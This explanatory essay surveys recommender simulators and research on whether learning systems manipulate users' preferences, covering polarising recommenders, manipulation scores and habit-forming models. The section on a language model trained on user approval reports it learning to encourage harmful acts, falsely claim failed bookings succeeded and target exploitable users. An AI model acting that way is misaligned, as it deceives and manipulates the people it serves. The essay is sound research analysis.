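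Virtual-Taobao's designers wanted virtual customers realistic enough to train recommenders that would work on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. They created these customers with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce convincing imitations of data. Because the customers' behaviour comes from a trained network, an experimenter can't create a control arm by deleting a hand-written rule for how recommendations influence preferences, and doesn't know the customers' true preferences. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also notes that a recommender's actions correspond directly to particular items in RecSim but not in Virtual-Taobao.

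RecSim, from Google Research, meets all three requirements. A researcher writes the users, the documents, the choice model and a transition model, which determines how a user changes after each recommendation. This change can depend on the user's previous state, the slate of recommended documents and the user's choice. The simulator holds the user's full state but passes only the observable part to the recommender, so an experimenter can record preferences hidden from the recommender. RecSim wraps the environment in OpenAI Gym, a standard interface through which a reinforcement learner sends actions and receives observations and rewards.

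RecSim NG, its successor, works similarly but adds tools for inferring hidden states. In an example from Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, a user's interests S change after the user consumes an item with features F and quality q:

S ← S + λq(F − S) + noise

Under this influence rule, a good item moves the user's interests towards itself and a bad one, with negative q, pushes them away. If λ is 0.1 and q is 0.5, each item closes 5 per cent of the gap between the user's interests and the item, so about 14 similar items would halve it. Google Research's *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* also lists satisfaction, fairness and safety among the long-term effects that simulation should help to assess.

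### Changing users as a success

RecSim's designers ran an experiment in which a recommender gained by changing its users' interests, and they saw this as a point in favour of reinforcement learning.

In that environment, each user has an interest in every topic, from −1 to 1, and a limited amount of time to spend. Interests shift as users consume documents. In one version of the rule that Ie and colleagues print, consuming a document on a topic nudges the user's interest I in that topic by

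y(1 − |I|)|I|

in size, where y is a constant between 0 and 1. With y at 0.3, an interest of 0.5 moves by 0.075 and an interest of 0.9 by 0.027. An interest of exactly zero never moves, so a user who is indifferent to a topic cannot acquire a taste for it.

Some topics have better documents than others, and document quality affects how quickly users run out of time. Users may start out interested in poor topics, but their interests move to better ones if the recommender learns which topics have more long-term value. Ie and colleagues report that planning ahead gave a recommender significantly more engagement than a myopic one achieved.

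This is close to what Kasirzadeh and Evans later called user tampering. The main differences are that the new interests are in better content and that the recommender can observe users' interests directly. But the experiment doesn't establish tampering by their definition, because a recommender that planned ahead might favour good documents even if interests were fixed, to make the session last longer. The right control would be to repeat the training with users who never change. RecSim could already support this, since Ie and colleagues mention that its transition model can be "vacuous", leaving the user's state unchanged.

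Another of RecSim's examples concerns satisfaction instead of interests. RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial, scores documents by "kaleness", from 0 for chocolate (high engagement now, regret later) to 1 for kale (low engagement now, satisfaction later). A user's net exposure to kale, n, changes after each document according to

n ← βn + 2(k − ½) + noise

where k is the document's kaleness and β determines how slowly the user forgets. Satisfaction is a function of n that stays between 0 and 1, and satisfied users engage more with whatever they choose. At β = 0.9, half the effect of a single document has gone after about seven steps. What users choose depends only on the documents' kaleness, so their tastes never change. Satisfaction here works more like loyalty in Krueger and colleagues' news service than like the interests of its readers.

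The tutorial also shows that a shared platform doesn't prevent the kind of mistake that *T-RECS* warns about. Its code reverses the sign in the equation, so kale lowers satisfaction, and it also gives kale the level of engagement meant for chocolate. But the choice rule still favours documents with low kaleness, so users in the code are most likely to click on the documents that are good for them, which is the opposite of what the text describes. If the code had reversed the choice rule too, the other two changes would be harmless, because "kaleness" would just be a misleading name for chocolate.

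### Stated reasons and likely ones

Carroll and colleagues say they needed users who could interact with a new recommender and whose true preferences they could check. Both needs are reasons to use simulated users, but RecSim would have met them, so they don't explain why the team wrote a new simulator.

Carroll and colleagues list RecSim with other studies that simulate users through hand-crafted rules of change, and they present their own method as an improvement because it learns those rules from data. But this criticism applies to the model that predicts how real users will change. The simulated users they tested the method on also followed a hand-written rule, which RecSim could have run. The researchers did not avoid standard tools in general, since they cite RLlib, a widely used library, for training their recommenders.

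Any further explanation must lie in the experiments' requirements. Krueger and colleagues trained a classifier by supervised learning, while RecSim is designed for reinforcement learning. This is a small obstacle, because a program connected through Gym can ignore the reward and learn from the clicks. The recommender could show all ten types of article in order, RecSim would return which one the reader clicked on, and the classifier could train on that click.

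The audience is harder to fit into RecSim. In the news service, ten reader types compete for a share of the visits. RecSim's original design simulates one user at a time, draws a new user for each session and assumes that nothing the recommender does to one user affects another. To reproduce the change in the mix of readers that Krueger and colleagues wanted to measure, a researcher would have to treat the whole audience as a single "user" whose state contains ten loyalties and a hundred interests. Google Research added outline classes for environments with several users in December 2019, but a researcher would still have had to implement them.

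RecSim could have represented the separate rates for loyalty and interests. Its simulated users can have interests, satisfaction and a frequency of visits, and the transition model can change each of these at a different rate.

Using tabular Q-learning does not explain Kasirzadeh and Evans's choice either. RecSim includes a tabular Q-learner, although Ie and colleagues recommend it only for the smallest environments. RecSim also includes a component that counts how often the recommender has shown each topic and how often the user has clicked on it. With three kinds of article, this gives the same six totals that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender receives as input. They could have used both the learner and the counting component almost unchanged.

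Carroll and colleagues had a better reason to write their own code. Their slates are distributions over 36 directions, whereas a RecSim slate is a list of documents. More importantly, their benchmark needed the probability of every possible next state to calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe about a user. A RecSim transition draws one next state at random and overwrites the current one. The researchers would have had to write the table of probabilities separately, and once they had it, simulating a user would take very little extra code. RecSim NG was a closer match because its planned library included Markov chains with finitely many states and exact calculation of beliefs about them, but Mladenov and colleagues warned that the first release would not contain all of it.

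Simplicity probably mattered in all three cases. When a recommender seems to have learned to change preferences, the experimenter has to rule out other explanations in the environment, and time budgets, document quality and noisy satisfaction would all add some. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) similarly argues that simulated users need not be very realistic, and that users designed to probe extreme cases can reveal the range of a recommender's behaviour.

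In *RecSim*, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) say that researchers can model only the aspect of behaviour that interests them, and that high fidelity is not an explicit goal. A RecSim environment can therefore be as simple as a bespoke one, but it takes more work to set up and check because its behaviour depends on the platform's code as well as the researcher's. At the end of 2019, installing RecSim meant first installing Dopamine, a library of reinforcement learners, from its source repository, and Dopamine required one particular version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. This extra work may have been reason enough not to use RecSim for an influence rule a few lines long.

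### The polarisable reader in RecSim

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is the easiest of the three to move. Following the tutorial, a researcher would write these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Document | An article that is left-wing, centrist or right-wing |
| User state | The reader's side, three click probabilities and the number of recommendations left |
| User sampler | A random draw from the five readers |
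| Choice | A click, with the reader's current probability for that kind of article |
| Transition | The polarisation rule |
| Reward | 1 for a click, 0 otherwise |

The transition might look like this in Python, with the range of polarisation factors from the earlier version of the study and the click limit from the main text of the published one:

```python
OPPOSITE = {"left": "right", "right": "left"}

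def update_state(self, slate_documents, responses):
    reader = self._user_state
    shown = slate_documents[0].side
    if shown == OPPOSITE.get(reader.side):
        factor = np.random.uniform(1.01, 1.10)
        p = factor * reader.click_prob[reader.side]
        reader.click_prob[reader.side] = min(p, 0.75)
    reader.time_budget -= 1
```

The function doesn't use the reader's response, and it never changes the centrist, who has no opposite side.

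Copying the tutorial too closely would ruin the experiment. Its update function reduces the time budget only after a click. That works in the tutorial because its users always click on something, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's readers ignore most articles. If only clicks used up the budget, every session would last until the reader had clicked 30 times, so the recommender would gain almost nothing by polarising readers. The tutorial also gives the recommender a noisy reading of the user's satisfaction at every step. A similar reading of the click probabilities would let the recommender skip most of the profiling phase.

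RecSim's standard choice model, the multinomial logit, also needs some care because it turns scores into probabilities, while the polarisation rule multiplies the probabilities directly. If not clicking has a score of zero, a click probability of 0.4 requires a score of −0.41, and raising that probability by 10 per cent, to 0.44, means raising the score to −0.24. It would be simpler to bypass the choice model and draw each click directly from its probability.

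In return, RecSim would give the researcher several learners to compare, including a deep Q-learner. It can also give a learner the last few recommendations and responses in order, which the six totals leave out.

The most useful addition might be a stronger bandit than the crude one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison. RecSim includes UCB1, which keeps trying options until it has enough evidence to neglect them. In a RecSim experiment with users whose interests never changed but strongly affected their clicks, Ie and colleagues found these click rates:

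| Recommender | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% |
| Tabular Q-learning | 20.2% |
| Deep Q-learning | 23.3% |
| UCB1 | 25.2% |

If UCB1 also beat tabular Q-learning when readers can be polarised, tampering would look like an inferior strategy that a weak algorithm had learned. If UCB1 did worse, that would be better evidence that tampering increases reward than Kasirzadeh and Evans's own comparison provides.

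Changing one line to set the factor to 1 would add the missing control arm. RecSim can also test a trained recommender on users with a different transition model, but the control would still require retraining, because a recommender trained on polarisable readers would probably keep showing opposing articles after the rule was removed.

Porting the rule to a standard platform would not make it more realistic. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises RecSim's own user model as too simple and says that, without enough data, its assumptions about users and items are unlikely to be accurate. The same criticism applies to any rule that a researcher writes by hand and runs on the platform.

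### Simulators since 2024

According to *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), a main goal of the earlier platforms was to evaluate reinforcement learning without expensive field tests. Newer simulators still focus on how well a recommender performs.

*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) includes nine ready-made environments. Some have an influence rule, under which a user's interests after each step become a weighted average of their old interests and the average features of the items they clicked on. Users can also become bored after too many recent clicks on one topic, and then they lose interest in it or stop clicking altogether for a while.

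The influence rule could reward a recommender for narrowing its users' tastes. Suppose a user likes four topics equally, and an item covers two of them equally. SARDINE scores the match between the user and the item as 0.71 out of 1. If old interests have a weight of 0.9, ten clicks on such items would raise the match to about 0.90. A better match makes a click more likely. Boredom works against this, because it penalises a recommender that keeps serving the same topic. Which effect is stronger depends on the settings.

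Deffayet and colleagues added boredom and influence to SARDINE so that short-sighted strategies would do badly and reinforcement learning would have an advantage. None of the four research topics they propose for the simulator concerns manipulation. The reward is the number of clicks, so a recommender that learned to narrow its users' interests would get a good score.

Still, SARDINE comes close to containing the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition calls for. Its SlateTopK-Bored and SlateTopK-BoredInf environments have the same main features, except that only the second has the influence rule. In both, the recommender receives the user's full state. A researcher could train the same learner in each, give the two trained recommenders identical users and compare the slates they choose. If the slates differed more than they do between repeated runs in a single environment, that would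 show that the influence rule had changed what the learner does. The researcher would then have to check whether users' interests had moved in a direction that earned more clicks.

Two simulators from 2026 are less suited to testing whether recommenders learn to change preferences. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) shows simulated users pages of films, games or books described in text, and the users can click on an item for more detail. Of its five built-in recommenders, one picks items at random, one shows the most popular items, and three predict tastes from patterns across many users. None of them plans ahead, although researchers can add their own.

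*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) pairs a simulated user based on psychology with a platform called WebSim, which loads saved copies of trained recommenders. WebSim's session data include the items shown and the user's clicks, but not the user's preferences. To test for manipulation, a researcher would need to read those preferences from the simulated user and train a recommender on that user's responses before loading it into WebSim.

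## What happened when later studies changed the users or the learner

Removing the influence rule from a simulation shows how much a recommender's behaviour depends on it, but no platform can remove people's capacity to change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tested an approach that a platform might conceivably copy. They let the readers in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service keep changing, but stopped rewarding recommenders for those changes.

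### Readers whose changes earn nothing

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment *delicate* if it is subtle, meaning designers would struggle to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are their main example. Nobody can write down which beliefs a recommender should produce, and it may be unethical to try.

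Their *path-specific objective* leaves out any reward that an action earns by changing the delicate state. The designer calculates an action's future reward as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. For the user who clicks on cookery videos half the time, and on car videos 30 per cent of the time until seeing one raises that to 60 per cent, the default might be that tastes stay as they are. At a discount factor of 0.9, always showing cars is then worth 3.0 instead of 5.7, because the calculation ignores the rise. Cookery is still worth 5.0, so the recommender shows cookery. But if a friend gets the user interested in cars, the calculation starts from the new click rate, so cars are worth 6.0 and the recommender switches to them.

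The recommender can therefore respond to changes in taste, but it does not act to prevent them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, unless it has already knocked the person in by accident, in which case it takes the short way.

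In the news service, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a service may earn loyalty by serving people well. They kept population-based training (PBT) and changed the score by which it ranks the networks. They calculated each network's score with one of three substitutes for its readers' current interests:

- the readers' initial interests
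- the interests they would have developed with a recommender that picks articles at random
- interests that follow a simple rule, under which each reader's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more popular at every step.

The first is close to the control missing from the original experiment, which was to rank the networks on readers who never change.

Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three versions reduced the change in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably affecting loyalty. The random-recommender version did slightly better than the others, and none added more than 15 per cent to training time. This is better evidence than Krueger and colleagues had that PBT increases drift partly by rewarding networks for changes they caused. Because the networks were about equally accurate with and without the new score, a difference in skill is unlikely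 to explain the difference in drift.

Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, did worse. Moving the networks between copies of the service at first slowed their learning and therefore the drift, but it eventually made the networks more accurate and the drift larger.

The two versions of the news service differ. Farquhar and colleagues write that, unlike Krueger and colleagues, they made ten recommendations in parallel at each step. This suggests that the original had one reader per step, which counts against one possible explanation of why a single reader type took over so quickly. Farquhar and colleagues also describe readers who click on the recommended article with a probability equal to their interest in it, and only those who click become more loyal. In the original equations, the recommended article doesn't affect the current click.

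The new click rule might explain the accuracies that seemed impossible. A reader with an interest of 0.9 in one kind of article would click on it 90 per cent of the time, so accuracies above 60 per cent would be easy to reach. Farquhar and colleagues say they kept the original set-up, and they thank Krueger for comments, so their description may be closer to the original program than the published equations are. But if interests can be negative, their description must be incomplete, because the probability of a click can't be negative.

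Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, which removes the incentive to change people, makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. Readers' interests in the news service are not stable in this sense. Even a completely random recommender changed them, and an accurate one changes them faster because it keeps showing the same topics. On a real platform, the content that a user finds most interesting might also radicalise them, and a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show it.

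In practice, the designer also needs a causal model of how recommendations affect preferences and a way to observe those preferences. Experiments alone cannot identify the relevant effects beyond one step, although a simulation can. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues did not include loyalty, so the incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict remained.

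### Paying a recommender to polarise

Sparr kept the political setting of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation but replaced the users and the learner. He gave recommenders rewards meant to make them manipulate users.

Each user has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Just over half the population comes from a bell curve centred on −0.5 and the rest from one centred on 0.3. Articles fall into seven categories, from far left to far right, and each has a hidden bias on the same scale as belief. If d is the article's bias minus the user's belief, the belief moves by an amount proportional to

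d(1 − d²)

In Sparr's model, an article less than 1 away from the user's beliefs pulls the user towards it, most strongly at a distance of about 0.58, and an article more than 1 away pushes the user away. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, articles only push users away. Sparr also multiplies the movement by the user's engagement, which starts at zero and grows with each click, so a new user's beliefs don't move until the user clicks on something.

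Users who don't click become less satisfied and may leave. With random recommendations, they start to leave after about 30 articles, and all have left by about 80.

Sparr trained three recommenders with a deep Q-network, the neural-network method that Kasirzadeh and Evans had decided against. One earned a point for every click. The polarising recommender earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles, and the depolarising one only for clicks on the three middle categories. All three lost a point if the user left. None earned points for changing users' beliefs, but the polarising one could earn very little from moderate users without doing so first.

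Sparr then tested these recommenders on 1,000 users for up to 500 steps, along with a random one and a simple baseline that samples for 25 steps and then always shows the category with the highest click rate:

| Recommender | Click rate | Users lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple baseline | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising | 51% | 23% |

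The polarising recommender gathered users into two groups, at about −0.8 and 0.8. It typically showed moderate users mildly partisan articles until they were engaged and then moved on to extreme ones. It had most trouble with users in the centre and lost close to 50 per cent of them, against 18 per cent overall. They had the furthest to go, and a user at exactly zero can only be pulled, because no article is more than 1 away. (Sparr writes that far-left articles helped to nudge mildly right-wing users to the left, but under his formula these articles would push such users to the right.)

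Depolarising users was harder, probably because the push didn't help with that. Sparr considers the lower click rates a strong argument against deploying manipulative recommenders, which is fair for the depolarising one. But the polarising recommender's click rate was only one percentage point below that of the recommender rewarded for all clicks, and it lost fewer users than the simple baseline, so the lost clicks would hardly deter somebody with a political motive.

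These results show that a learner that sees only clicks can steer a belief it never observes. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary recommender would have an incentive to do so. Suppose someone pays the owner of the bar with the salted snacks for every customer who asks for water, and he then salts the snacks. This shows that salt makes people thirsty and that he can discover this. Because the new payment depends on thirst rather than sales, it doesn't show whether he would have salted them to increase his normal takings, which is the incentive that corresponds to the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment.

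The better comparison is Sparr's recommender that was rewarded for all clicks, and it behaved differently from the one in the earlier study. On average it avoided extreme articles, even for users with extreme views. It left the population with fewer extreme views than before, though the distribution of views had two distinct peaks. It got no more clicks than the simple baseline.

The likely reason is that Sparr's click rule depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief, not on how extreme the belief is. A user at 0.8 is no more likely to click on a perfectly matched article than a user at 0.2. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a polarised reader clicks more than an unpolarised one could, so a recommender can gain clicks by polarising readers. Sparr's users did change under the simple baseline, which bunched them into seven narrow ranges of belief. There are seven categories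 of article, and repeatedly showing a user one category pulls their belief towards the middle of it, whether or not this increases clicks.

### Scoring recommenders for manipulation

In *Understanding or Manipulation* (a 2022 preprint, later published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*), Zhu, Qin and colleagues set out to measure manipulation by the kinds of recommenders that companies use. Their benchmark, Mirror, first shows each simulated user every item separately to measure what the user likes before a recommender is involved. The highest-scoring items are the user's favourites. Mirror then exposes the user to a recommender and records the click rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites.

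The Manipulation Score compares these two figures with those for the same items ranked by initial preference:

exp( max[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0] + max[(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0] )

Here C is the recommender's click rate and F is the share of clicks on favourites. C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities for the comparison ranking. The score runs from 1 (no manipulation) to e², or about 7.4. Preference Shift, a separate measure, compares the user's ranked favourites before and after a series of recommendations. It is 0 if the two lists are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

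The first two experiments use a single list at a time, so users have no opportunity to change. The recommender can instead exploit the way one item affects how users see another. In a hypothetical choice between forms of transport, one option is slower and more expensive than a second, and seeing it makes the second look good. In one example, putting this decoy near the top raises the click rate from 25.6 to 26.4 per cent, while the share of clicks on the favourite falls from 50 to 24 per cent. This is a form of manipulation, but it doesn't change users' preferences.

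For the second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a click model trained on records of 35,000 search queries. They compared three learned recommenders with two reference policies, one that ranks by initial preference and one that tries every order and picks the one with the most expected clicks:

| Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
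| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

SetRank, which considers how the items in a list affect each other, got slightly more clicks than the other two, which score each item separately. LambdaFM nevertheless has the higher Manipulation Score. This exposes a weakness in the formula, which can't distinguish a manipulative recommender from one that is bad at finding what people like. A recommender that halved the share of clicks on favourites without gaining any clicks would score e^(1/3), or 1.40, which is higher than the score of the policy that maximises clicks.

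The other two experiments let users change over a series of recommendations. One uses the RecSim environment, where documents vary in quality and users' interests can move towards better topics. Zhu and colleagues trained two networks to predict clicks, a DNN and a GRU, and only the GRU took the user's recent clicks as input. Half the training data came from a policy that follows users' initial interests and half from one that plans ahead.

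| Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial interests | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
| DNN | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
| GRU | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Planning | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |

The planning policy got fewer clicks than the first policy for nine rounds and more after that. RecSim's designers presented this sort of result as a success, whereas Zhu and colleagues count it as manipulation. The results fit both readings because neither measure accounts for whether the new favourites are better than the old ones.

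The last experiment uses a user model trained on records from games published by the Chinese company NetEase. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning produced a Preference Shift of 0.77, while the policy that always follows initial preferences produced 0.65, so most of the measured shift happens without any attempt to raise clicks. The users in these experiments are programs fitted to records of how people responded to other lists, although Zhu and colleagues write that the experiments show "real users" can be manipulated.

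Their most useful finding is that when more of the training data came from a manipulative policy, the recommenders trained on it generally got more clicks, and a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. A myopic click predictor can therefore learn manipulative behaviour from its predecessor's logs. Going back to myopic recommendation may not end the manipulation, because the platform would probably train the new recommender on data the old one had shaped.

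### Users who form habits

In all these simulations, users change according to a fixed rule. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the user a second learner. It models social media use as a general-sum Markov game, in which the user and the recommender each choose actions and receive their own rewards, and one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

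The user combines two ways of valuing an action. A habitual system remembers how rewarding the action has been, and a planning system works out where it leads. The value of each action is

Q = β × (planned value) + (1 − β) × (habitual value)

Suppose a user can stop scrolling, which both systems value at 0, or continue, which is worth 1 by habit but −2 once the user thinks about the consequences. The user continues if β is below one third. The recommender influences the user by providing the rewards that form the habit, without changing the user's tastes.

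In simulations by Livella and colleagues, a brief session has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a prolonged one, which can lead to harmful after-effects. The engagement-maximising recommender gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The researchers added a second module with roughly the opposite aim, which gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each combination of settings.

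With the engagement-maximising recommender, users for whom most content was addictive mainly developed what Livella and colleagues classify as addictive behaviour. Users for whom little was addictive gradually left the platform. The second module led to more balanced use, but many users eventually stopped using the service. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped, as did having both modules learn from every interaction. The paper reports these outcomes in words, without percentages, so it's hard to judge how large the improvements were.

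Unlike Carroll and colleagues' simulation, this model includes a way for engagement to harm the user. But the harm is an assumption, because long sessions have harmful after-effects by design. The recommenders are bandits, which don't plan ahead. A user may become addicted because the recommender keeps supplying what the user accepts, without the recommender having learned that habits bring more reward later. The model is therefore better suited to comparing remedies than to testing for user tampering.

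### A language model that learns from its users' approval

Carroll and Dragan, who worked on the 2022 study of preference shifts, later moved from recommenders to chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) replaced both the learner and the users with language models. The main learner was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Another copy of the same model usually simulated the user's judgement by rating the learner's replies.

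Training repeats a short cycle. The chatbot talks to many simulated users, the program picks out the conversations with the best and worst ratings, and an algorithm makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. Williams and colleagues used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- In therapy conversations, users want to do something harmful, such as drink or steal, and like to hear encouragement.
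- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails but the user can't see this.
- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to try something risky, and their later ratings depend partly on whether they did.
- In political conversations, users like agreement.

Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agree with extreme political views. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became considerably more harmful.

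At first, every user gave feedback that encouraged this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2 per cent were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and to behave badly only with them. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can give harmful replies to the 2 per cent without getting worse feedback from the other 98 per cent. It still targeted the exploitable users when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

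The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when it supplied up to three quarters of the data, although it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training was more effective in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making them instead.

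This gives the earlier studies only limited support. The conversations lasted one or two turns, so the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as those in preferences. The advice conversations come closest to user tampering, because the chatbot influences what the user does and then receives a better rating, but the researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. They also tried optimising over up to ten turns, which would have given lasting influence more time to raise the chatbot's ratings. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

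The study shows that a learner can exploit its users without having a long horizon or changing their preferences. It provides little evidence on whether a learner with a long horizon would also change those preferences. The incentive is still built in, but it now comes from the prompt that tells a model how a user should rate replies, rather than from an equation.

### Language models in place of users

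Other researchers have kept the recommender and replaced only its users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model users scrolled through pages of only action and horror films, and also rated films of all kinds. After more than about 20 pages, they tended to rate action and horror higher and very different genres lower. *SimUSER* describes this as a replication of the exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they see often, but calls for further validation with other data.

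The paper doesn't derive this shift from a formula for exposure, which makes the result more interesting than one that follows directly from an influence rule, but also harder to interpret. The model may be imitating how people's tastes change, but it may also be responding to a prompt full of action and horror films, or to descriptions of the exposure effect in its training data.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, built a much larger simulation, with 5,000 users choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys. A language model writes each user's starting profile from a real customer's purchase history. In each of 15 cycles, the user picks one item from a list and gives a reason, and the recommender then retrains on all the choices. Every few cycles, the language model reviews the user's history and rewrites the profile.

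Yang and colleagues compared two traditional recommenders with two *generative* ones, which produce a sequence of codes identifying an item instead of scoring items from a fixed list. The generative recommenders generally continued to show each user a wider range of products, and users' lists became similar more slowly. Larger generative models preserved more variety. But the study measured what users saw, not what they wanted. The recommenders also learned to continue a sequence of choices, without a reward for later engagement, so a narrowing range would not show that they had an incentive to change users' preferences.

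One advantage of a language-model user is that it can respond to a film description or an argument that no experimenter anticipated, so a learner can discover strategies that nobody wrote into the environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could only vary the order of three kinds of article, whereas the chatbot in the booking conversations learned to raise doubts about the trip.

The drawback is that the experimenter can no longer read a user's exact preferences at every step. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the nearest equivalent is a paragraph of text, and the model may choose for reasons that aren't in the paragraph. The model also explains each choice, but a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

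The influence rule is also hard to find because it is spread across several places. Part of it is in the instructions for rewriting profiles, which tell the model to keep the original profile as an anchor and so presumably limit how far a user can drift. The rest is in the memory of recent choices and somewhere in the model's parameters. An experimenter could build a partial control arm by freezing the profile, emptying the memory and retraining the recommender. But this would also remove information that a person with stable tastes might use, such as having bought a stapler last week.

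Changing one line of a user's description can change more than one thing about the user. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators in which some traits are supposed to determine what users like and another only how long they browse. The browsing trait also affected preferences, and the error carried over into measurements of satisfaction. An experimenter who made users browse for longer could therefore find that their apparent tastes had changed, even if the recommender had not changed them.

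## Whether people change as the simulated users do

The influence rules in all three founding simulations have some basis in research on people, but the researchers themselves chose how large each change is, how long it lasts and what else it affects. Experiments on people are relevant to these choices, although most measured what people said they believed or liked, whereas a recommender's reward usually comes from clicks.

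### A headline seen twice

In the simulated news service, an article in the top position always increases the reader's interest in that kind of article. Krueger and colleagues base this on evidence that people find a fake news story more accurate if they have seen it before, which "thus presumably" makes them more interested in such content later.

The evidence comes from *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018). In one experiment, 949 people looked at 12 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half real and half fake, and said whether they would share each one. After about a minute of unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 12 new ones on a scale from 1 to 4. Fake headlines scored 1.77 on average if participants had just seen them and 1.65 if they had not, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Overall, 73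 people rated the fake headlines they had seen as accurate, compared with 38 for the new ones. The effect also appeared for headlines that carried a fact-checkers' warning and for those that went against the participant's politics, and in another experiment it appeared after a week.

The illusory truth effect is well established. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, it appears in people aged 5 to 80, and with trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims. Lyons (2023) found it in three nationally representative American surveys that repeated headlines after about two weeks. It was strongest in people over 60, though the differences between age groups were small.

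The step from "more accurate" to "more clicks" is doubtful. Pennycook and colleagues asked about sharing only when participants first saw the headlines, so their data can't show whether repetition changes what people share, and they didn't measure clicks. A reader may click on a headline because it is hard to believe, or skip one because they have already read the story. Pennycook and colleagues also mention an analysis of Facebook before the 2016 election, in which the top fake stories got more shares, likes and comments than the top real ones. Perceived accuracy is evidently not what mainly drives engagement.

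*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing this step. The researchers showed 160 people 30 statements about health, then asked how much they would like to share these and 30 new ones, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 41.0 for repeated statements and 38.8 for new ones. Repeated statements also seemed more accurate to participants, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for the whole difference in sharing. A second experiment, with 100 people and general knowledge statements, gave similar results. But both experiments recorded only what people said they would share. The researchers also note that earlier studies of political content had mixed results.

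People's beliefs can also change without changing what they plan to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them 0.33 standard deviations more accurate than people who had seen them once did. The two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated.

The effect of repetition may be fairly strong on a real feed, because people scrolling through one are probably thinking more about whether a headline is interesting than whether it is true. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repetition made headlines seem more accurate to people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not to people who had first rated how truthful they were.

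The rule in the news service also assumes a broader effect than these experiments tested. They repeated the same headline or statement, whereas the simulated reader becomes keener on every article in the same category. A person who has come to believe one false story about a senator doesn't necessarily want to read more about senators. The simulated reader's interest also always rises, while Pennycook and colleagues found that repetition has limits. Among 409 people, it raised the rating of plausible but false trivia from 3.39 to 3.77 on a six-point scale, but it had no effect on ratings of statements such as "The earth is a perfect square".

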